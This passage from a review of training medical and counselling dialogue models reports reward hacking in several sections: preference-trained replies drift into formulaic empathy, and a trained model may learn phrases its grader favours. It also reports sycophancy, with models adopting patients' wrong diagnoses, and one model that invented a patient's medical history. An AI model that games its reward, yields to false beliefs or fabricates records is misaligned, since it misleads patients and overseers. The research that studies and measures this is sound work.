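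Their remedy, called Dynalize, works in a cycle:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and the current list of penalties. It looks for a fault that appears in replies scoring above their group's average, because those are the ones training reinforces.
2. It describes the fault as a rule that a judge can check on a single reply. The rule needs evidence from at least two groups of replies, and a second check rejects it if an existing penalty already covers the fault.
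3. At most one new penalty joins the list each time. A penalty leaves the list when none of the replies in a step trigger it any more.
4. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward:

*R* = *r* − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A reply with a preference score of 1.4 that triggers two penalties ends up with 0.4, below a reply that scores 0.9 and triggers none.

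The system found 20 faults in counselling. Many exaggerate things that good listeners do, such as restating the patient's words at length, offering reassurance nobody asked for or announcing an insight the patient hasn't had. Other faults include asking several questions at once and giving unrequested lectures on psychology. When one patient said that his irritation "kinda took over", the model trained on preferences alone summarised his week, praised his self-awareness and offered a list of techniques, while the model trained with penalties asked what that had looked like in the moment.

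| MindEval score | Preference score only, best point | Preference score only, end | With penalties, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic replies | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

Too much practised empathy harmed both the relationship with the patient and the clinical work. The penalties mostly improved style, adding only 0.07 points for clinical accuracy compared with stopping training at the best point. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges found an advantage for it at least as large.

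The researchers tried two other remedies. In one, the counselling model talked with a simulated patient for several turns during training, so the preference model could detect repetition. In the other, they retrained the preference model on about 15,000 new pairs of replies that showed the faults they had found. In both cases, quality still rose and then fell. Most of the faults after retraining were new, so correcting the known biases had not made the reward safe.

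Dynalize can penalise only what appears in the replies, so it would not penalise a doctor model for failing to ask a question. Some of its penalties could also harm diagnosis. For example, one discourages disclaimers such as "tell me if this misses the mark", but a doctor model should say when it is unsure.

### Patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis

Models can give in to a patient's mistaken belief even without warmth training. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models on 1,391 written cases. After each model had ranked its likely diagnoses, a simulated patient spent three turns insisting on a different disease without adding any new symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's wrong belief in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that belief was medically close to the correct diagnosis.

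| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis (belief close to the truth) | Adopted an invented disease | MedQA accuracy lost, in points (belief close to the truth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% | about 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% | about 12 |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% | 17.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 31.9 |

MedGemma is a version of Gemma with extra medical training, which evidently helped. Newer and larger models generally did better, but all nine lost accuracy. Even when the patient expressed only mild doubt and named no disease, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the results may not hold when it is on.

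*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates in 1.2 million trials with five open models. The models gave up a correct answer 6.99% of the time when a user challenged it, and went along with a false claim 2.53% of the time when it came in the first message. They gave in more often to users who claimed to be physicians than to laypeople (9.0% against 5.1% for challenges). An invented source made the false claim more persuasive in a first message but less persuasive as a challenge.

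The two studies' results probably differ so much because Ping and colleagues asked general health questions with settled answers and challenged each answer once. Manoranjan and colleagues asked for a diagnosis from a list of symptoms, which is less certain, and their patients pushed back repeatedly. Ping and colleagues also found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models, so a single "sycophancy rate" for a model means little without knowing which questions were asked.

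Neither study varied how warm the models were, so they can't show that empathy causes sycophancy. But they show a gap in training with cooperative patients. If Wendi accepts whatever the doctor model says, the model never has to defend the right diagnosis against her belief that she has an allergy. ResidencyRL trains with some adversarial patients who argue back, but they are rare.

### Raising empathy while keeping the facts

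Some methods aim to add empathy without changing the medical content. Luo and colleagues let a doctor write the reply and use a language model only to edit its tone. They worked with 163 messages from patients who had had prostate surgery, together with their doctors' replies. To check the edits, another model lists the medical facts in both versions and calculates two scores:

recall = facts from the doctor's reply that the edited version keeps / all facts in the doctor's reply

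precision = facts in the edited version that the doctor's reply supports / all facts in the edited version

Suppose Wendi's doctor writes "Stop the lisinopril and go to the emergency department." The edited reply keeps both instructions and adds sympathy and a promise that the swelling will be gone by tomorrow. Recall is 2/2, but precision is 2/3 because the doctor never made that promise. The sympathy affects neither score. Early edits contained some errors and speculation, so the researchers added stricter instructions. They report that editing made the doctors' replies significantly more empathetic and preserved facts better than letting a model write the whole reply.

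Ibrahim and colleagues also told a model to rewrite replies without changing the facts, yet the models they trained on those rewrites made more errors. Checking each edited reply against a doctor's original avoids that problem, because the original remains the standard. A developer could use the same two scores in a reward, but only where a correct reply already exists.

In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) trained models for conversations with patients and their caregivers. They used direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, to improve factual correctness as well as empathy, politeness and simplicity. They report that both factual accuracy and the human qualities improved. The models answered caregivers but did not have to find a diagnosis by asking questions.

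Another approach is to be warm only when the situation calls for it. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm throughout, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. It scored highest when told to respond warmly to feelings and directly to factual questions. Training a model to choose its tone was less successful. All three small models trained to use a professional tone for medical questions and a warm one for emotional support lost 2 to 4 points on MedQA, slightly more than when every answer was warm. However, the researchers assigned the tone by subject, and some patients, such as a frightened man describing chest pain, need both tones in one reply.

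## What trained doctor models gained in communication and in diagnosis

Lai and colleagues, with Doctor-R1, and Liévin and colleagues, with ResidencyRL, each trained a doctor model on simulated patients and measured its communication and diagnostic accuracy before and after. This is the most direct way to check whether rewarding good manners lowers diagnostic accuracy. Both models communicated better after training and neither got worse at diagnosis, but the gains were uneven.

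### Doctor-R1 before and after training

Lai and colleagues tested Doctor-R1 on MAQuE, where it interviews simulated patients, and on 500 HealthBench conversations, where it writes a single reply. They also trained a version without the process reward, so only the final diagnosis earned points. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Measure | Untrained | Rewarded for diagnosis only | Full reward |
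|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis (MAQuE) | 49.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| Relevant facts uncovered (MAQuE) | 33.5 | 36.1 | 38.5 |
| Empathy (MAQuE) | 43.2 | 63.2 | 93.8 |
| Accuracy (HealthBench) | 28.6 | 34.4 | 37.8 |
| Communication quality (HealthBench) | 49.4 | 60.0 | 64.2 |

The version rewarded only for the diagnosis got fewer diagnoses right than the version also rewarded for each turn. The turn rewards as a whole therefore seem to have helped diagnosis rather than distracted the model from it, but empathy has little weight in them and may not have contributed to the improvement.

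The model's empathy rose much more than its accuracy. It gained 51 of the 57 points available for empathy, but only 11 of about 36 for accuracy. The accuracy ceiling is lower than 100% because even GPT-5, given the complete file, correctly diagnoses only 85% of MAQuE cases. Twenty of the empathy points came from other parts of the training, without any reward for individual turns.

The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Lai and colleagues report every MAQuE accuracy as a whole percentage, which would fit a test of 100 cases. If so, chance could account for a good part of an 11-point rise. Some of the gain may reflect better medical knowledge rather than better questioning of patients, because the model's score on 200 MedQA exam questions, which involve no patient, rose from 63.5% to about 83%.

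On 300 harder HealthBench conversations, training raised Doctor-R1's communication quality from 56.7 to 63.9 and its accuracy from 19.0 to 24.3. That was the highest communication quality of any model in the comparison. GPT-5 scored 60.8 for communication quality but 38.6 for accuracy, so a developer who chose between the two models on communication quality alone would pick the much less accurate one.

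In one published case, good questioning and good manners did not always go together. A 35-year-old man has coughed up about half a litre of blood, but his first message mentions only a four-day cough. GPT-4.1 asked routine questions and never found out about the blood. DoctorAgent-RL also missed it and diagnosed a viral infection. Baichuan-M2 found out about the blood and gave the right emergency advice, though Lai and colleagues fault it for a lack of empathy and for not asking about some risk factors. Doctor-R1 asked what the cough was like, found out about the blood, asked how much there was and told him to get urgent help. Doctor-R1's grader gave Baichuan-M2's consultation 0.40 and the ones that missed the emergency between −0.5 and −1.0, so in this case the reward ranked safe advice above manner. Lai and colleagues chose the example, so it can't show how often the reward does this.

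Two physicians also rated Doctor-R1's consultations an average of 4.30 out of 5, almost the same as Baichuan-M2's 4.31. On medical accuracy alone, Baichuan-M2 scored higher, 4.50 to 4.00. The published ratings don't include the untrained Qwen3-8B, so they can't be used to confirm that training caused the improvement.

### Removing the reward for empathy

Lai and colleagues also retrained Doctor-R1 with the empathy and humility weights set to zero, and separately without the veto. The table's first two columns show HealthBench scores, and the last two show scores from Doctor-R1's own grader.

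| Training | Communication | Emergency referrals | Safety violations | Empathy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.16 | 54.44 | 0.80% | 4.39 |
| No weight on empathy and humility | 39.40 | 54.31 | 1.00% | 3.88 |
| No veto | 46.86 | 52.72 | 1.80% | 4.19 |
| No process reward | 39.05 | 52.21 | 1.80% | 3.82 |

Without the soft-skill weights, the model communicated worse but handled emergency referrals about equally well, so rewarding empathy did not visibly worsen its referrals. The comparison doesn't include diagnostic accuracy. Testing the model trained without these weights on MAQuE would show whether it diagnoses better than the version trained with them.

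The communication score also depends on more than tone. HealthBench sorts its conversations into categories, such as "communication" and "emergency referrals", and each category's score covers everything in its rubrics, including medical content. The researchers removed humility along with empathy, so the loss could come from removing either.

The communication score of 39.40 may be wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, two models have identical results on all 13 HealthBench measures, to two decimal places, although one learned with a different algorithm and the other chose its stored examples by similarity alone. Both score 39.40 on communication and 46.86 on another measure, and 46.86 also appears in the row without the veto. At least one of these sets of results is probably a copying error, which may extend to this table. The separate empathy score also fell, which suggests that communication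 did get worse, but the size of that loss needs checking.

Removing the veto more than doubled the rate of safety violations. If the rate covers the 500 test conversations, violations rose from four to nine, which could easily be chance. The result is weak evidence that the veto works.

DoctorAgent-RL allows a rougher comparison, because its reward has no term for empathy. In Lai and colleagues' MAQuE test, it scored 50 for accuracy and 66.6 for empathy, below Doctor-R1 on both. Baichuan-M2, whose rubrics can include empathy, scored 57 and 65.2. DoctorAgent-RL therefore had the lowest accuracy of the three, but scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2 for empathy. These differences may have nothing to do with the reward, because the three systems started from different language models and Baichuan-M2 has about four times as many parameters as the other two. In a blind comparison by Feng and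 colleagues, evaluators compared 100 of DoctorAgent-RL's consultations with those of other models. They ranked it first for diagnostic accuracy, the quality of its questions and the information it covered, but did not rate empathy.

### ResidencyRL with ordinary and adversarial patients

Liévin and colleagues tested ResidencyRL on 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial cases that were not used in training. Because the scores start from very different levels, the table also shows each gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score. For example, a rise from 3 to 4 out of 5 covers half the distance.

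| Measure | Ordinary cases | Distance covered | Adversarial cases | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rated at least 4 out of 5 | 86.4% to 88.4% | 15% | 81.0% to 88.0% | 37% |
| Overall management | 3.98 to 4.52 | 53% | 3.94 to 4.51 | 54% |
| Building a relationship | 2.85 to 3.27 | 20% | 2.96 to 3.57 | 30% |
| Responding to emotions | 2.63 to 3.06 | 18% | 2.74 to 3.57 | 37% |
| Asking about social circumstances and lifestyle | 1.31 to 2.64 | 36% | 1.57 to 2.67 | 32% |

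By this measure, diagnosis improved about as much as the response to emotions on both ordinary and adversarial cases. The comparison is approximate because the diagnosis row shows how many diagnoses were good, while the other rows show average ratings. The improvement on ordinary cases amounts to about four more good diagnoses and could be due to chance.

The model also became safer in some respects with the adversarial patients, who hide or play down important information. It missed a red flag in 31.5% of cases, down from 45.5%, and failed to ask a critical question in 43.5%, down from 65.5%. It recommended a contraindicated action in 16.5% of cases, down from 21.5%, but this difference could be chance. The share of cases in which it underestimated the urgency barely changed (4.0% before and 4.5% after). The model is still far from safe, but these errors would be hard to reduce by improving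 tone alone.

The same kind of automatic grader produced both the training reward and these test scores, so the scores mainly show that the model learned what the grader rewards. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the tests outside the training environment as their main evidence.

### Diagnosis outside the training environment

AgentClinic and another benchmark, CRAFT-MD, have their own simulated patients and their own ways of checking the diagnosis.

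| Test | Cases | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, cases based on exam questions | 215 | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, cases based on hospital records | 200 | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, after interviewing the patient | 1,273 | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| CRAFT-MD, from a complete written case | 1,273 | 81.3% | 84.5% |

Liévin and colleagues report that none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. The AgentClinic gains amount to nine and thirteen more correct diagnoses. But all four differences are in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement than any one of them alone. They give no sign that training for communication harmed diagnosis.

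On CRAFT-MD, the trained model gained 4.7 points when it had to interview the patient and 3.2 points when it received the complete case. If both differences are real, they suggest that much of the improvement came from interpreting facts rather than collecting them. On multiple-choice questions about the complete cases, the trained model did slightly worse, scoring 93.7% instead of 94.2%.

In the strongest test, clinicians compared the trained and untrained models side by side on 97 cases without knowing which was which. Both models used the same expert-written prompts and tools. The clinicians preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of cases, its management plan in 75.3% and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0%. For empathy and tone, they preferred the trained model in 29.9% of cases, preferred the untrained model in 8.2% and saw no difference in the rest. Of the four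 areas, empathy and tone showed the smallest difference, which suggests that training did not mainly teach the model to sound caring.

The clinicians' preference for a diagnostic assessment does not measure how many diagnoses were correct, however. After reading a much more thorough interview, they may also have rated the diagnosis that followed more highly. One published case shows why thoroughness should be judged separately. A 64-year-old man writes that he couldn't speak properly twice that morning and that his wife saw his face droop, which suggests a brief blockage of blood to the brain and a high risk of a stroke. The untrained model advised emergency care after very few questions, then invented a medical history for its notes. The trained model asked about his illnesses, medicines and family over about ten turns before sending him to the emergency department.

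The reviewing physician preferred the trained model, and its accurate notes would help the hospital. Liévin and colleagues say that the questions caused no meaningful delay, but each one postpones the most important advice, and a patient may stop replying before receiving it. It would be safer to tell him to go to hospital at once and ask the remaining questions while he waits for transport.

### Why some gains were larger than others

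Communication improved far more than diagnosis on AMIE Mx, a benchmark that follows 120 simulated patients through three visits each. The table shows four of its six categories.

| Category | Untrained | Trained | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication with the patient | 83.7% | 92.2% | 52% |
| Management reasoning | 80.1% | 88.4% | 42% |
| Precision and memory of earlier visits | 90.0% | 92.7% | 26% |
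| Diagnosis and management | 90.4% | 90.7% | 3% |

The gain of 0.3 points in diagnosis and management is not significant. This initially seems to fit what critics of the reward would expect, because ResidencyRL's formula gives communication and style together as much weight as diagnosis.

But the gains don't follow the weights closely. In the tests with ordinary patients, the model closed 36% of the gap to a perfect score on questions about social circumstances and 15% on diagnosis, although the whole intake part of the reward has half the weight of diagnosis. A misweighted reward could still have held diagnosis back. Researchers would have to retrain the model with different weights to find out, because comparing it with the untrained model can't show what those weights would have produced.

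A ceiling effect is a simpler explanation, since a model that starts at 90% has little left to gain, but it can only be part of the explanation. Precision and memory started from almost the same level and still improved by 2.6 points. The remaining errors in diagnosis may be harder to fix. The graders' scales also have ceilings. On 299 cases written by clinicians, the automatic score for diagnosis rose from 4.98 to 5.00 out of 5, so it could hardly have registered an improvement. But when clinicians compared the two models on 97 of these cases, they preferred the trained model's diagnostic assessment in 66.0%.

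Some skills may also be easier to learn than others. Liévin and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving the untrained model five of the best consultations from training as examples in its prompt. Its communication score rose from 0.508 to 0.541 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the gain from full training. Its score for asking about the patient's background rose from 0.401 to 0.521, more than half of the gain from full training. Diagnosis did not improve. A few examples are evidently enough for a model to copy part of a good doctor's manner and routine questions, but not enough to make it better at diagnosing new patients.

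The automatic grader's scores may also overstate the gains in communication. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored both the training consultations and AMIE Mx, so the trained model may have learned phrases that it scores highly. Clinicians saw little difference in empathy, which fits that suspicion. But they judged different cases, and the expert-written prompts may already have made the untrained model sound kind.

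For ResidencyRL, ceiling effects and grader bias are more likely explanations for the larger gains in communication than a reward that sacrificed diagnosis. The tests on which communication improved far more than diagnosis used an automatic grader, whereas clinicians' ratings improved more for diagnosis than for empathy. Doctor-R1 is harder to judge because no comparable clinician ratings exist for its untrained version. Training closed 89% of the gap between its empathy score and a perfect score, although empathy had little weight in the reward, which suggests that MAQuE's empathy score is easy to raise.

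### The argument against pure reward hacking

Liévin and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against pure reward hacking, because a model that had only learned to exploit its grader should improve on the training rubric but not elsewhere. ResidencyRL improved on several sets of unfamiliar cases with different rubrics, including 300 cancer cases, although it had never trained on cancer patients. Clinicians who took no part in the training also preferred it.

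The argument is sound, but much of the transfer evidence comes from related graders. Gemini models scored AMIE Mx, the cancer cases and the 299 clinician-written cases, so a habit that one of them scores highly could raise all these scores. AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD are less vulnerable to this because they compare the final diagnosis with a known answer, but their results are the ones that were not statistically significant. The main independent support is therefore the clinicians' comparison.

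Oncologists who reviewed 100 of the cancer cases also found that the trained model took more focused histories and spotted red flags earlier. But they noticed that it often asked several questions in one message, which could overwhelm a patient who has just learned that they may have cancer. This habit persisted even though ResidencyRL's simulated patients are supposed to answer only the first question in a message, which should have discouraged it.

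A model can become a better doctor while also learning to produce what its grader favours. The grader tended to favour the trained model even where clinicians didn't, which suggests that this happened to some extent. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based on a grader's opinion is easier to over-optimise than one based on what happens to patients. They add that their training was short, so the effect of longer training is unknown. In some of the rubric experiments on single medical questions, quality began to decline only after 200 steps or more, so improvement up to the end of the published training curves, at roughly step 100, doesn't rule out a later decline.

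### Real patients

Feng and colleagues tested DoctorAgent-RL with 20 real patients, who ranged from their twenties to their eighties and described their actual health problems online. The model correctly named the exact condition for 14 of them (70%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The researchers present this as proof that skills learned from simulated patients carry over to real ones. The trial shows that the model can complete such conversations and is often right, but they did not compare it with the untrained model or with a doctor. The evaluators scored the diagnosis, the advice and the questions, so the trial offers no evidence on empathy.

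In a larger study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with a version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version was Gemini 2.5 with detailed prompts and no added medical training. The developers tested the prompts on simulated patients but didn't use those patients to train the model, so the study can't show whether such training works. It does show how conversation ratings and diagnoses can turn out with real patients.

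Eight weeks after the appointments, doctors used each patient's medical record to determine the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses had included it for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and AMIE had ranked it first for 55. Physicians who didn't know which suggestions came from AMIE found its diagnoses about as good as those of the clinic's doctors and its treatment plans about as safe. They rated the doctors' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

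These results may overstate AMIE's accuracy somewhat, because the clinic's doctors received its transcript and its list of diagnoses before they saw the patient. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement that AMIE's list could have influenced. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group. But reading the list may also have improved the doctors' own diagnoses, which would make AMIE look worse by comparison.

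In interviews, patients often called AMIE empathetic and said it made them feel understood. They were noticeably less positive about its honesty and its handling of confidential information than about most other qualities. When patients and physicians rated the same aspects of the conversations, the physicians' ratings tended to be higher, so a grader that agrees with physicians about bedside manner may still rate it higher than patients would.

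Brodeur and colleagues also followed AMIE's list of likely diagnoses through each conversation. Uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not the final list contained the right answer. A reward for growing confidence would therefore be about as large for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one, and a confident tone could easily mislead a patient who takes it as a sign of accuracy.

A physician watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. The physician spoke up in three conversations, once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct a date. With 100 conversations, the absence of stops is compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%. The clinic's staff had also excluded anyone who seemed to need emergency care. A man having a heart attack who said his chest pain was indigestion could still have been included, but the study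 was not designed to test whether AMIE would recognise the heart attack.
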